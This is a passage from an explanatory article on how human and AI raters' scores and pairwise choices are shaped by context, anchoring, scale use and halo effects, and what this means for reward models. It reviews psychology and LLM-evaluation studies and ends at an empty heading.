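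Telling raters to ignore luck is unlikely to be enough, since people who believed that outcomes shouldn't count were still influenced by them. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced the bias. Developers could also collect one score before revealing the result and another afterwards, as Liang and Gebreegziabher did with their participants. For the untested command, the first score would have to be based on the decision, because the rater would not yet know whether the files had survived. Developers could keep that score if the second one rose after a lucky success, but they would have reason to use the second if it fell because the result exposed a false claim.

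## How earlier outputs and reference numbers shift a score

Raters usually score many AI outputs in one sitting. A mediocre answer may look good after five poor ones, and a rater who has just given three 6s may give another out of habit. A model that treats each score as a true value plus random error leaves out both effects, because it assumes that earlier outputs and scores don't affect the current score.

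Contrast shifts a judgment away from the items a person sees before or alongside the current one. For example, a fair answer may get a higher score after a poor answer than after an excellent one. Assimilation shifts a judgment towards those items. Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a number or example the person saw beforehand, such as a model answer labelled "100".

An observer can't tell from the scores alone whether an earlier answer raised or lowered the next score. If a rater gives an excellent answer a 7 and the next answer a 5, the 5 may be too high because the rater had just typed a 7, or too low because the excellent answer made the next one look weak. To find out, the observer needs an independent estimate of the second answer's quality, such as its average score from other raters who saw the answers in random order.

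### The last item and the last score

Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, used such estimates to measure contrast and assimilation at the same time. First, 26 people rated photographs of men's faces from 1 to 8, and the researchers took the average rating as each face's attractiveness. Then 25 female students rated 80 of the faces twice in random order. The researchers fitted this equation to each student's ratings:

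rating = constant + a × (current face) + b × (previous rating) + c × (previous face) + error

On average, a student's current rating rose by 0.21 points for each extra point they had given the previous face (b = 0.21), and fell by 0.23 points for each extra point of that face's attractiveness (c = −0.23). The shift towards the previous rating appeared in 24 of the 25 students, and the shift away from the previous face's attractiveness appeared in all 25.

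These two effects can mask each other. A face that was one point more attractive also got a rating about 1.1 points higher, so the upward and downward effects on the next rating nearly cancelled on average. Simply comparing the ratings that followed attractive and unattractive faces would have shown almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Pegors and others in which participants alternated between rating how dark one person's hair was and how attractive the next person was. Their attractiveness ratings moved towards the number they had just given for hair, and away from the attractiveness of the person they had just seen. This makes it less likely that some of the drift towards the previous rating comes from mood, as when a student feels generous for ten minutes and gives several high ratings in a row.

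When Huang and colleagues had people say their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key, the drift towards the previous rating weakened, so part of it probably comes from repeating a movement. They also alternated faces with ringtones, and found that ratings of faces still drifted towards the number just given to a ringtone, but the contrast with the previous item disappeared. Pegors and others, however, found no carry-over when people alternated between rating faces and rating the temperature of places.

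Nobody in these experiments rated AI outputs, but many annotation forms ask for several scores in a row on the same scale. If one score influences the next, a high score for helpfulness could raise the score for safety that follows.

### Range and rank

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge each item against a weighted average of all the relevant items they have seen or remember. He called this average the adaptation level. Some expectation-based models use a similar baseline, the typical answer.

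Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, replaces the average with the whole set of items. It gives each item a judgment J between 0 and 1:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its rank, measured as the share of the other items it beats. The weight w is how much the range matters compared with the rank. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) reports that studies typically find range and rank about equally important, so w is about 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score is 1 + 6J.

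Here is what the theory predicts for an answer worth 6 in two different sets:

| Worth of the answers in the set | R | F | J | Score from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, **6**, 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 2, **6**, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

The worst and best answers are the same in both sets, so R doesn't change. But the answer worth 6 beats three of the other four in the first set and only one in the second, which lowers its score by 1.5 points. An answer worth 8 in the second set would get 4.75, the same score as the answer worth 6 in the first. A reward model trained on both sets of scores would learn to score these two answers equally.

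Parducci attributed the effect of rank to raters' tendency to use every point on the scale about equally often. A rater who sees mostly good answers therefore starts giving scores of 1, 2 and 3 to answers that are only slightly worse than the rest.

The range also affects scores, so one outstanding answer can lower the scores of all the ordinary ones. If the best answer in the first set were worth 7 instead of 10, R for the answer worth 6 would rise to 0.8 and its score to 5.65.

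### Testing the theory with salaries

Helson's theory also predicts that the answer worth 6 gets a higher rating in the first set, where the average is 5, than in the second, where the average is 7. Birnbaum and Rouvere therefore looked for a case in which average and rank would shift a rating in opposite directions. They gave people a list of 22 salaries that colleagues earned for the same job, and asked how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 7. The list had two versions, both running from $40,000 to $52,000.

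People liked a salary of $46,000 significantly more when it ranked 14th from the bottom than when it ranked 9th, even though it was slightly below the average when it ranked 14th and slightly above it when it ranked 9th. If they compared salaries with the average, they should have liked it at least as much when it ranked 9th.

A second experiment tested whether rank alone could explain the ratings. Thirteen salaries kept the same ranks in four lists, but the lowest salary on a list was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. All 13 were rated highest when both endpoints were low, and lowest when both were high. Of the six theories that Birnbaum and Rouvere compared, only range-frequency theory accounted for the results of both experiments.

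These results come from people who used the scale in the expected way. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 104 of the 325 participants separately, including 34 who rated every salary 1 and 14 who rated every salary 7. Some of those who gave only 1s commented that nobody could live on so little, and some who gave only 7s commented that the salaries were unbelievably high.

### What raters compare an answer with

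Such comments suggest that people also compare an item with things not on the list. Among participants who worked full time, those earning more than $52,000 rated the same salaries lower than those earning less did.

People's beliefs about what others receive can shift a score, even when they have no experience of it. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) asked 152 students how prompt various waiting times for feedback on their work would be. Students were less dissatisfied with a 23-day wait when it was the second shortest on a list than when it was the fifth shortest, although both lists had the same average and endpoints. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students what they thought happened at other universities. Students' satisfaction with their own university depended on where they believed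 it ranked, and these beliefs varied widely. Brown and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and quality are different quantities, and recommend measuring quality directly where possible, for instance by counting the days students wait for feedback.

The item being rated can also determine what people compare it with. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe an earlier finding that people rate 9 as "bigger" than 221 when separate groups judge each number. Presumably 9 makes people think of single digits, and 221 of other numbers in the hundreds. The effect disappears when the same people judge both numbers.

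Prompts may work the same way. A question about a capital city brings to mind other answers to easy questions, and a request for a travel plan brings to mind other travel plans. This would explain how raters could use a different baseline for each prompt without anyone telling them to.

### Scores from different batches

If raters compare an answer only with others in the current set, range-frequency theory predicts that scores cannot measure progress. Adding 2 to the worth of every answer changes neither any answer's position in the range nor its rank, so every score stays the same. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, notes that the average judgment depends on how skewed the set is. Scores are high on average when most items lie near the top of their range, whatever that range is.

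If developers collect scores for one model in March and for its successor in June, and each group of raters sees only one model's answers, the average scores may be similar even if the second model is much better. Raters who remember older chatbots would notice some of the improvement. A safer method is to mix answers from both models in the same session, so that raters judge them against the same set.

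Replacing a 7-point scale with a slider will probably not remove the effect of surrounding items on scores. *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) cites work by Parducci showing that this effect shrinks as the scale gains points but grows with the number of distinct items. Parducci found only a small effect with five items and a 100-point scale. Mellers and Birnbaum had students rate the darkness of 11 dot patterns and still found a large effect on a 100-point scale. Annotators who score hundreds of different answers are closer to the second case.

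### When the rest of the set is still to come

Range-frequency theory is simplest when raters can see the whole set. Annotators usually see one output at a time, and must score the first before they know what the others are like. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles of different sizes. They asked 240 online workers to say how large each of five circles was compared with the whole set, using ten bins from "lowest 10%" to "top 10%". Workers could not change an answer once they had given it. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

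Scores for circles shown first were bunched together, presumably because the workers left room for more extreme circles. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got somewhat higher scores.

In another experiment, 25 workers scored five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 scored the same large circles twice. The last five circles, identical for both groups, averaged 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. But the workers' task was to score each circle relative to its set, so much of this difference was correct. Someone who knew each set in advance would have averaged 8 for the last five circles in the first group and 5.5 in the second. The experiment shows that people quickly adapt their scale to what they have seen, which causes a problem only if somebody later reads the scores as absolute.

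The order can also reverse a comparison. Wang and Pananjady propose a simple model of how this happens: the score of an item is its rank among the items so far, divided by one more than the number of items so far. A rater who knows nothing about the set in advance, and who thinks all orders equally likely, makes the smallest average squared error by scoring this way. Here are its predictions when the smallest circle comes first and the second smallest comes last:

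| Position | True rank (1 = smallest) | Rank so far | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Fifth | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers a sequence of circles in which the last was larger than the first, and 40 of them gave the last circle a lower score than the first. At the end, 25 of the 50 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of those 25 had still scored it lower, because their scale had changed since the first circle. When another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, only one scored the smaller of the two higher.

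### Correcting for order

Wang and Pananjady's correction uses the model in reverse to infer a ranking from the scores. It goes through the items in the order the rater saw them and inserts each one into the ranking at the place where its predicted score would be closest to its actual score. In the table above, the fifth circle scored 0.33. The possible predictions for a fifth item are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, so the method infers that this circle is second from the bottom of the five seen so far and places it just above the first circle. The resulting ranking is correct.

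Real raters start with some idea of what to expect, so a more general version of the method treats them as having already seen a number of imaginary items. The larger this number, the less the method changes the original order. Developers could choose the number by testing raters on items whose true order is known, or by having two raters score the same sequence and picking the number that makes the two corrected rankings agree best.

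The results on real data were mixed. For the 240 workers who saw all 120 orders, the ranking from the raw scores was already good, and the method overcorrected it, especially when it assumed few imaginary items. The method helped in the other two experiments, where the orders were chosen to cause trouble, but in the one with ten circles it needed a suitable number of imaginary items. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the method to supplement the raw scores rather than replace them, for example to flag a job candidate for another look.

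Applying the method to AI outputs would require a record of the order in which each rater saw them, and the answers would have to belong in a single ranking. Giving every rater a different random order is easier. Each answer then follows good answers for some raters and poor ones for others, so the reward model can treat the shifts as noise. This works only if the mix of answers in a session is unrelated to their style. If, say, all the answers in one session came from a strong model that often uses bullet points, contrast would lower the scores of many good answers with bullet points, and the reward model could learn to penalise bullet points.

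Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people rated how subjective texts were, from 0 to 100. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next texts lower. This is one person's impression, and the texts were news articles and web pages, not chatbot answers.

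### A reference answer worth 100

Developers can try to stop the scale from drifting by giving every rater the same reference point. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested how this affects scores. They trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations and had 77 online workers score the replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half the workers also saw the reply from the original conversation, with a value of 100 on both qualities. Some workers scored both qualities on one screen, and the others used separate screens.

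| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| Mean score, separate screens | 61.25 | 69.02 |
| Agreement on readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Scores moved towards 100 in both versions. Agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other.

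Taking more time did not seem to reduce the anchor's effect. When both questions were on one screen, the mean among people who took longer than average was 39.65 without the reference and 72.35 with it. Among faster workers, the two means hardly differed. These groups had only around ten people each, so the pattern may not replicate.

Higher agreement among raters who see a reference reply doesn't prove that their scores are better, because the raters may share an error. A conversation can continue in many good ways, but if the reference is a joke, raters may all give a thoughtful reply a low score because it is so different. To show that a reference makes scores more accurate, researchers would have to compare the scores with something else, such as whether people want to continue the conversation.

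Higher scores are not necessarily errors either. A score of 60 on an open-ended scale has no fixed meaning without a reference, and the reference is there partly to provide one. Santhanam and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number or the text caused the shift. The number 100 might raise scores while a very good reference reply lowers them by making the chatbot's replies look worse.

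The example numbers in a set of instructions can shift scores on their own. In one part of Mellers and Birnbaum's study, students judged how dark each dot pattern was compared with a standard pattern worth 100. The instructions gave examples of possible answers, such as 300 for a pattern three times as dark. For some students the examples went up to 300, and for others up to 900. The second group gave much higher numbers to the same patterns, although both groups were free to go beyond the examples. Instructions for annotators often include sample scores, which may shift the scores developers get back.

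### Does the answer look different, or only the scale?

The answer worth 6 gets 4.75 in one set and 3.25 in the other. It may seem better to the rater in the first set, or it may seem equally good in both while the rater uses the numbers differently.

The two sets also share answers worth 2 and 10, which score 1 and 7 in both. In the first set, the answer worth 6 scores 3.75 points above the worst answer and 2.25 below the best. In the second set, it scores 2.25 above the worst and 3.75 below the best. If the answer really seems different in the two sets, raters of one set should disagree with raters of the other when asked directly which gap is larger. If only their use of the scale has changed, they should agree.

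Mellers and Birnbaum ran this test with their dot patterns. Some students saw mostly light patterns and others saw mostly dark ones, but six patterns appeared in both sets. The two groups rated these six differently. But when students judged the difference in darkness between two patterns, the order of the differences by size was about the same in both groups. Apparently each pattern looked equally dark to both groups, and the other patterns in the set affected only how students turned darkness into numbers.

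Other evidence suggests that context can change people's judgments themselves, as well as how they use the scale. Huang and colleagues attribute contrast between faces to perception, partly because it disappeared when a sound came between them. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* reports that people's memory of a value is biased by how closely other values cluster around it. Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, found that context can reverse which of two things people prefer. They asked people how pleasant they found simple drawn faces that differed in nose width or in the gap between the eyes. People's ideal moved towards the average of the faces they had seen, so which of the same two faces they preferred could change. A change in how people use the scale can't cause this reversal, as long as they give a higher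 number to the face they like better.

The difference between darkness and pleasantness may matter for ratings of chatbot answers. More dots always make a pattern darker, but a nose can be too wide or too narrow. Some qualities of an answer, such as the number of factual errors, are like darkness, while length, formality and level of detail are more like nose width. If raters spend a morning reading long answers, they may come to prefer longer ones.

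This distinction determines what developers can repair in training data. If raters change only how they use the scale, the scores from one session still contain the right order, and developers can convert them to ranks or pairs within that session. They should not compare a 5 from one session with a 4 from another. Even within a session, pairs of answers that the rater saw close together are safer, because under Wang and Pananjady's model, neighbouring items always get scores in the right order but distant ones may not. If the raters' ideals change, however, the order changes too, and converting the scores cannot recover what raters would have preferred had they seen the same answers alongside different ones. Developers can then address the problem only by controlling which answers raters see.

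### What pairwise choice removes

When a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt, they don't give a score, so they can't change how they use a scale, repeat a previous number, or be influenced by sample scores in the instructions. A generous mood raises their opinion of both answers, as Thurstone noticed. If Mellers and Birnbaum's result for dot patterns also holds for the quality of answers, most of the distortion that range-frequency theory describes should disappear when raters choose between answers.

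Even when raters compare answers instead of scoring them, their choices can shift as their idea of a good answer changes. A rater who has come to expect long answers may choose the longer of two, even though they would have chosen the shorter one an hour earlier. If raters see more than two answers at once, the additional answers can also change which of two they prefer, as in the decoy effect.

Context may affect choices again when people compare different kinds of things. Mellers and Birnbaum asked students to compare the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, and this time the comparisons did depend on which other patterns the students had seen. They suggest that people first judge the pattern against other patterns and the circle against other circles, then compare the two positions. People may do something similar when they decide whether a poem or a summary is better.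 Comparing answers to different prompts could help developers discover raters' baselines, but for the same reason it would not give them a context-free measure of worth.

Pairwise choice can also add a bias of its own, because raters in a hurry may favour the answer on the left. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B, and being on the left adds 1 point to either answer. With a β of 1, raters choose A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. Developers will therefore conclude that the gap is 2 points if A is always on the left, and that there is no gap if A is always on the right.

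Developers can deal with this by randomizing which answer appears on the left. Raters then choose A 69% of the time, which correctly ranks A first but makes the gap look like only 0.8 points. If developers also record which side each answer was on, they can estimate the preference for the left and subtract it to recover the full gap.

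## How people use rating scales, and why scores and choices disagree

Two raters can see the same answers in the same order, think equally well of each one, and still give different scores. Researchers use the term "scale use" for the habits that cause these differences. Lenient raters give higher scores overall. Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, while others mostly use the ends. When most answers are good, many raters bunch their scores at the top.

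### Same opinions, different numbers

Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater hold identical opinions of four answers, but the lenient rater scores them between 4 and 7 while the strict rater uses the whole scale.

| Worth to both raters | Lenient rater's score | Strict rater's score | Lenient score minus that rater's mean | Strict score minus that rater's mean | Standardised score (both raters) |
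|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | +1.5 | +3 | +1.34 |

A score of 5 is below average for the lenient rater but above average for the strict one. Subtracting each rater's mean removes this difference in leniency, but the strict rater's scores are still twice as spread out. Standardising, which also divides by each rater's standard deviation, makes the two sets of scores identical.

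Both corrections assume that the raters saw comparable answers. Suppose two equally lenient raters split the work. One sees the two worse answers and gives them 4 and 5, and the other sees the two better ones and gives them 6 and 7. The raw scores put all four answers in the right order. After subtracting each rater's mean, each rater has one −0.5 and one +0.5, so the answer scored 5 now beats the answer scored 6. Standardising can also magnify trivial differences. If a rater gives 5, 5, 5 and 6 to four nearly equal answers, the last one gets a standardised score of +1.73, which is higher than any in the table.

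Assigning answers to raters at random helps if each rater scores many of them. If the worth of answers has a standard deviation of 2, the average worth of a random batch has a standard deviation of 1 for four answers and 0.2 for 100. Developers can also give all raters some of the same answers and use only those to estimate how strict each rater is.

A rater's average score can reflect their expectations as well as how they use the scale. According to expectation-based models, someone who expects a lot from chatbots will give lower scores throughout. Subtracting the rater's average from their scores removes the effect of this disappointment along with that of any strictness, which is a problem if developers want to know whether users are satisfied.

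No correction can recover differences that the scale didn't record. If an answer worth 10 were added to the table, both raters would have to give it a 7, the same as the answer worth 8. The clarity scores in *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, had this problem. Language models nearly always write fluently, so these scores hardly varied, and their correlation with the rest of the scores was only 0.10.

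### Measuring and correcting scale use

Scale use can differ widely even among experts with shared instructions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts first saw reference paintings for each level of the scale, and could look at them again at any time. Their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. Each expert judged one of three types of painting, so the paintings may explain part of such large differences, but probably not all.

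Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed a statistical model that estimates people's scale use and their opinions together. Hans, Allenby and colleagues (2011), in *Covariance Decompositions for Accurate Computation in Bayesian Scale-Usage Models*, set out its details. Person i has a hidden response to question j, which we can write as:

Y(i, j) = μ(j) + τ(i) + σ(i) × e(i, j)

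Here μ(j) is the average response to the question, τ(i) shifts all of the person's responses up or down, and σ(i) sets how widely they spread. The last term, e(i, j), is the person's own deviation from the average, which can be correlated across questions. A set of thresholds then turns Y into a score. On a 10-point scale, a person gives an 8 if Y falls between the seventh and eighth thresholds. The thresholds are the same for all people and questions, but they can be unevenly spaced, so the step from 9 to 10 can be larger than the step from 5 to 6.

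Rossi and colleagues applied the model to a survey in which 1,811 customers answered 10 questions about an advertising product. The correction changed the correlations between the questions considerably and made the ratings track customers' actual purchases more closely. A lenient customer and a delighted one may both give 9s throughout, so the correction could remove real satisfaction as if it were leniency. If it had mostly done that, the corrected ratings should have tracked purchases less closely.

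The method needs many ratings from each person. In *rscaleUsage*, the documentation for software that fits the model, McCulloch and Rossi warn against using the method on surveys with only a few questions. It can estimate a shift and a spread for an annotator who scores hundreds of answers, but not for a user who leaves a single thumbs-up.

Differences in how strictly people rate also make separate qualities look more closely related than they are. A lenient rater gives high scores for both accuracy and tone, and a strict rater gives low scores for both. If developers pool these raters' scores, accuracy and tone will be correlated even if they are unrelated.

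### The halo effect

Separate scores can also be correlated because of the halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgments of individual qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. A rater who enjoys a chatbot's friendly tone might give it a high score for accuracy without checking any facts.

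HUMAINE, a large study run by the research recruitment company Prolific, provides some evidence of this. As *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes, participants choose a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. They then say which model was better, or call it a tie, on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they pick an overall winner.

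Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance across these five responses. A factor is a hidden quantity that statisticians infer from how responses vary together. If all five responses were equally correlated, 65% would mean a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two. Prolific concludes that participants mostly record one overall impression and the four specific questions partly repeat it.

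Leniency cannot explain this result, because the participants compared models instead of scoring them. A halo effect could explain it, but the responses may also be correlated because one of the five is the overall verdict, which should correlate with the others, and because a better model may really be better at several things. To isolate the halo effect, researchers could insert a factual error into one version of an answer and check whether people also judge its tone to be worse.

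The same votes show that people can sometimes tell the qualities apart. In about 17% of the decisive votes, participants preferred the losing model on at least one of the four specific questions. Prolific notes, for example, that some people chose the friendlier model even though it accomplished less. Petrova and colleagues also found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. An ordinary conversation about cooking or sport may give people little reason to think one model is safer than another.

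Separate scores for accuracy, tone and other qualities therefore contain some of the same information. A reward model trained on accuracy scores may partly learn what people like in general, so giving accuracy more weight than tone may change the trained system less than developers intended. Having someone check specific claims is a safer way to measure accuracy itself.

The amount of overlap probably depends on the task and the questions. In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, the analysis of ratings supported five factors instead of one, but the researchers chose five partly so they could compare human and AI reviewers, and a common statistical rule suggested other numbers. Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), seven language models scored simplified texts and agreed more on a single overall score than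 on separate scores for meaning and simplicity.

### Why a score and a choice can conflict

Ranking each rater's answers by score removes differences in how raters use the scale, but the ranking can still conflict with that rater's choices. Psychologists have found that these conflicts can be systematic.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and, separately, to put a price on each bet. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite pattern was much rarer, so random error is a poor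 explanation.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, because it is also in dollars, and then adjust too little for the odds. When people choose between bets, the odds count for more. The response format can change how much weight people give to each attribute, and some psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences as they answer.

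In 1996, Christopher Hsee showed that a reversal can occur even when the format stays the same. People said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some saw only one dictionary, and others saw both together:

| Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see two dictionaries together, they can easily compare the number of entries, which then outweighs the cover. Hsee called judging one option alone separate evaluation and judging options side by side joint evaluation. Attributes that are hard to judge in isolation gain weight in joint evaluation.

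When raters see a single chatbot answer, they can easily judge whether it is neatly formatted, but often struggle to judge whether it is complete and accurate. A rater who doesn't know who governs South Africa might give "Jacob Zuma" a good score for being brief and direct. If the rater also sees an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa, they at least learn that one of the two must be wrong.

However, joint evaluation is not always the better guide to what users want, because people usually read one chatbot answer at a time. Raters who see two good answers together may choose based on a small difference, such as a slightly warmer greeting, that a user would not notice.

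### Scores and choices for the same AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other half saw pairs of answers and either chose the better one or called the two equal. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did both tasks on a larger set of answers. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison.

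| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and choices give the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Scores and choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.) In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common on a 7-point scale when scores bunch at the top, and about 80% of the answers scored above 4. Two answers that both get a 7 count as tied, even if a rater would prefer one of them when asked. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, people's scores and choices favored different answers 34% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5.

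Even allowing for ties, scores and choices agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Given how often each format produced ties and winners, unrelated judgments would match on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. The actual rates were about 8 and 4 percentage points higher.

It is harder to say how much of the human disagreement comes from the format. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so the 59.4% disagreement rate includes ordinary differences of opinion. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, scores and choices agree 63.1% of the time, so a fourth person's choices would have matched the majority's about as well as the scores did. The comparison isn't exact, because the scores and choices in the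 table each combine three workers' judgments, which should make them less noisy than one person's. The format may still have some effect, but the 59.4% figure greatly exaggerates it.

In one follow-up test, annotators again scored each answer from 1 to 7, but saw two answers together instead of one at a time. The two sets of scores ranked the answers differently in 58% of 500 pairs. Based on Hsee's work, we would expect some disagreement, because showing the answers together was the only planned change. But without a repeat of the separate scoring, we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

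### Do scorers like density and choosers accuracy?

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people give higher scores to denser answers but favour accuracy when they choose between two. The evidence is thin. It comes from written explanations for a small set of answers, and one of the main examples suggests the opposite.

In that example, Alpaca had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was short and followed only some of the instructions. The other was a rambling story that broke more of them. The short answer got scores of 4, 4 and 5, and the story got 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one of them called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". The scorers seem to have checked each answer against the instructions, while some of the people comparing answers considered which was more interesting.

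In the larger dataset, people showed no sign of preferring longer answers in either format. Scores didn't rise with length, and the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Length is only a rough measure of density, so these results don't rule out the suggestion, but they give developers no reason to rely on it.

### Each format favoured the system trained on it

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it predicted to be best. People judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model, using either scores or choices. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

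| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Scores | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The reward model trained on choices was clearly ahead when people made choices, but not when they gave scores. The 0.7-point difference in the bottom row is too small to show that the other model did better when people gave scores.

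The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a version of the experiment with smaller reward models, the system trained on choices won 47.3% of the time when GPT-3.5 judged by choosing, against 43.9% for the system trained on scores. When GPT-3.5 judged by scoring, the system trained on scores won 47.7% of the time, against 42.0% for the system trained on choices. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each system may have learned tendencies specific to GPT-3.5 in that format.

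A reward model trained on scores normally uses a different loss from one trained on choices, which could have caused the pattern. To rule this out, the researchers converted the scores into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. Each system still did better when evaluated in the format its reward model was trained on. A developer who compares two training methods using only scores or only choices may therefore choose the wrong one.

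### Newer models and closer pairs

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Bansal and colleagues also tried GPT-4, whose scores and choices disagreed on 50% of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, most of them newer. Each one judged six answers per question in both formats. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

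| Judge | Scores match choices, easy set | Scores match choices, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |

The hard set is the fairer comparison with Bansal's results, because Bansal's pairs also came from a single model. On that set, GPT-5-Chat's 41.5% is almost the same as GPT-3.5's 42%, although the newer models look far more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the easy set. The two studies used different answers and procedures, so the similar figures don't prove that nothing improved, but they suggest that the conflict between scores and choices depends heavily on how close the answers are.

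Feng and colleagues argue that AI judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even for the same question. When a judge wrote down its criteria once per question and used them for every pair, its choices depended less on the order in which the answers appeared, with 16.1% fewer inconsistent pairs. Hsee similarly found that what people compare something with affects which attributes matter to them.

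People also struggle with close pairs. Feng and colleagues showed each pair to two different people, with the answers in opposite orders. The two people's choices conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Similarly, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that AI judges ranking school texts and student essays were inconsistent mainly on pairs that people had ranked close together.

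Scores and choices can agree well when items differ widely and each result combines many judgments. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that experts' direct scores for one set of texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a scale built from people's pairwise choices. The items in training data are often more alike, because developers commonly ask raters to compare several answers from the same model.

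### Using both formats

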